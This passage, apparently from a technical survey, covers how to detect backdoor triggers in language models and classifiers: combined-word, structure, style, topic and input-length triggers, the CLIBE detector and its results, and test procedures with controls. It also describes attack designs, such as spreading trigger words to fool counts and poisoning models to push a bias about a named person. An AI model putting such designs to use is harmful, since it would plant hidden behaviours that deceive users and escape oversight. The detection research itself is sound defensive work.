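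These extra texts make the trigger words harder to find with simple counts. Suppose the invented set of 10,000 film reviews has a three-word trigger in 100 positive reviews, and the attacker adds each pair of trigger words to 50 further reviews, half of them positive. If the words don't otherwise occur, each is in 150 positive reviews and 50 negative ones, so its log ratio is only 1.09, the same as for "seriously" in the earlier example. But all three words occur together in 100 positive reviews and no negative ones, which gives a log ratio of 4.62. Counting neighbouring words would miss this, because the three are rarely next to each other.

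If a backdoor needs three words together, deleting any one of them from a text that triggers the behaviour stops it, but inserting any one alone into another text does nothing. These two results together are a good sign that a candidate word works only in combination with others. To find the others, the searcher can delete the words of the text one at a time, putting a word back only if the behaviour stops without it. If the backdoor depends only on the presence of its trigger words, only those words will remain. This takes about 60 runs for a 60-word text. The searcher then inserts the remaining words together into fresh texts to test them.

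This procedure also works for words that fit naturally into a request, which surprisal would miss. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested such triggers in models that use software tools. The backdoor activated by accident on 0.8 to 1.2 percent of 5,000 general queries with a one-word trigger, 0.2 to 0.3 percent with two words, and 0.1 percent with five. The ASR was above 94 percent in every setting. Even at 0.1 percent, a log of 5,000 ordinary queries would contain about five activations, enough to begin a search.

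The attack in *BITE* gives different results because it links the label to a set of words, each of which adds some evidence. Inserting one of them may change a few labels, and deleting one from a text with several may change nothing. The searcher has to add and remove the words in groups and compare them with control groups of the same size.

#### Sentence structure and style

Structure and style triggers have no fixed wording. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the attack rewrites "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Other attacks rewrite the text as poetry or song lyrics, or let a language model continue it, in which case the trigger is the difference between machine-written and human text.

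When the trigger is a sentence structure, word counts can still find words that the structure tends to produce, such as the openings "when" and "if" that probably exposed the paraphrased samples in He and colleagues' training sets. Inserting "when" into new texts would then show whether the model responds to the word or the structure. Z-TREE counts grammatical patterns directly, so it can identify a structure as the candidate.

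Scores for single tokens work less well on triggers that are not words. In the *IMBERT* experiments, deleting the tokens with the highest gradient norms hardly weakened a structural trigger. The similarity between attention heads, which Jin and colleagues measured, can be used to flag a text with such a trigger but not to identify the structure.

To check a structure, the searcher rewrites fresh texts to use it without changing their meaning, and rewrites suspicious texts to remove it. The control is a rewrite into another structure, because any paraphrase can change a classifier's output. If rewrites with sentences beginning with "when" change the label of 90 texts in 100 and the control rewrites change 8, the structure is a good candidate. Replacing "when" with "whenever" or "as soon as" would test whether the structure works without that word. Style needs the same check, with a different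 style as the control.

#### CLIBE

Zeng and colleagues test for a backdoor without searching for the trigger. Their method, CLIBE, makes a small change to the model's parameters and checks whether this activates the backdoor. They argue that a style or structure trigger relies on a group of units in the model that are inactive on clean text, and that the right parameter change can activate them without the trigger.

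For each pair of a source label and a possible target label, CLIBE proceeds as follows:

1. It collects ordinary texts that the model assigns to the source label with high confidence, by default from Wikipedia articles.
2. It adjusts the query, key and value matrices of one attention layer, within a fixed limit, until the model gives up to 80 of these texts the target label.
3. It runs the altered model on the other texts and calculates a margin for each, which is the raw score of the target label minus the highest raw score of any other label.
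4. It sorts the margins into intervals of width 0.5 and calculates their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the margins in each interval.

In a backdoored model, the change should affect the other texts in the same way, so their margins are close together and the entropy is low. CLIBE flags the model if any pair of labels has an entropy below 2.0. In one comparison of toxicity classifiers, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one. Zeng and colleagues chose entropy over the average margin because an attacker can train the backdoor to give less confident answers, which lowers the margins but doesn't necessarily spread them out.

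The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, with 40 backdoored models for each combination of trigger, dataset and model type. The table shows the average share of backdoored models that each method detected. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct trigger words.

| Trigger | CLIBE (percent) | PICCOLO (percent) | DBS (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written continuation | 97 | 38 | 68 |
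| Writing style | 95 | 13 | 25 |
| Sentence structure | 89 | 29 | 20 |

CLIBE flagged about 3 percent of clean models on average, and at most 10 percent in any setting. It did less well when the backdoor worked only on texts with one particular label: it detected 96 percent of backdoors triggered by style, 75 percent of those triggered by machine-written continuations, and 58 percent of those triggered by a sentence structure. Poisoning 1 percent of the training data instead of 10 percent lowered detection to 80 percent in one setting, but it also lowered the attack's ASR from 97 to 85 percent.

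Zeng and colleagues also ran CLIBE on 49 popular models from the public repository Hugging Face and flagged one. A false-positive rate of 3 percent would produce one or two flags on average even if all 49 were clean, so the flag alone is weak evidence. The researchers say they sent Hugging Face detailed evidence of the flagged model's backdoor behaviour.

When CLIBE flags a model, it reports a suspected pair of source and target labels but not the trigger. The searcher then rewrites source-label texts in several styles and structures and checks which rewrites the model assigns the target label.

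#### The subject discussed

The topic of a text can also trigger a backdoor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such triggers semantic and uses "syntactic" for triggers made of rare tokens, although other papers use that word for sentence structure.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to mention whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. The training data also included normal answers to questions about other kinds of music, so that the model would not mention whales in response to music in general. The model mentioned whales on 79 percent of new prompts about classical music and 2 percent of other prompts. A second model took a negative view of Elon Musk in all its answers to new prompts about him and in 1 percent of its answers to other prompts.

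The second model also responded 97 percent of the time when the prompt used only "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in its training data. Replacing every name with a description tests whether the trigger is a subject or a word. If the behaviour continues, the name was not the trigger. The control is a similar prompt about a different subject, such as another public figure, or a jazz musician instead of a composer.

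If the trigger is a subject rather than a particular word, gradients might mark "Mozart" in one prompt and "sonata" in the next. Neither word would look like the whole trigger, but a list of the top words from many prompts would suggest the subject. This is also the one case where YAKE and KeyBERT have an advantage, because they pick out words that describe a prompt's subject. They would still give the same result for a harmless prompt about Mozart, so the searcher has to compare prompts that produced the behaviour with prompts that did not.

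Someone who knows the target behaviour can search by subject directly. Suppose they write ten prompts on each of 300 subjects and count the answers that mention whales. If the background rate is 2 percent, the chance that at least one harmless subject reaches five out of ten is about 1 in 5,000. Classical music, where the rate is 79 percent, would probably reach seven or more.

#### Input length

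The models in *MetaBackdoor* change their behaviour when the input reaches a certain number of tokens. Inserting a candidate makes a text longer, so the basic check can give a false positive with this kind of trigger. If the threshold is 90 tokens and a text has 89, inserting any one-token word will activate the backdoor, and deleting any word will deactivate it. Testing control words reveals the error because they all work as well as the candidate.

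The researchers used integrated gradients as a first diagnostic. No fixed word stood out, but scores were higher around and after the threshold. They treat this only as a correlation because it does not show which property of the long text matters.

They then changed one property at a time in a Gemma-3-4B model that sorts news articles by topic and gives the label "World" to inputs of 90 tokens or more:

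| Input | Change | Labelled "World" (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 tokens | None | 24.2 |
| 30 to 60 tokens | All position numbers raised by 40 or 80 | 24.2 |
| 30 to 60 tokens | Distances between positions doubled | 81.7 |
| 30 to 60 tokens | Distances between positions tripled | 100.0 |
| 50 tokens | None | 26.7 |
| 50 tokens | 50 filler tokens added that the model ignores | 26.7 |
| A different article, 100 tokens | None | 100.0 |

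About a quarter of the short articles belong under "World", so 24.2 percent is the baseline. Lengthening the input with ignored tokens had no effect, and neither did shifting every position by the same amount. Stretching the distances between the same words activated the backdoor. The model therefore responds to the apparent distance between the tokens it reads, which normally increases with the length of the text.

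Changing position numbers requires control over how the model runs. Through an ordinary interface, the searcher can still shorten a suspicious text, lengthen clean ones with neutral sentences, and replace the words of a long text while keeping its token count. If only length affects the behaviour, the next step is to measure how often it appears at each length. The frequency may rise gradually, because inputs slightly shorter than the threshold also sometimes activated these backdoors.
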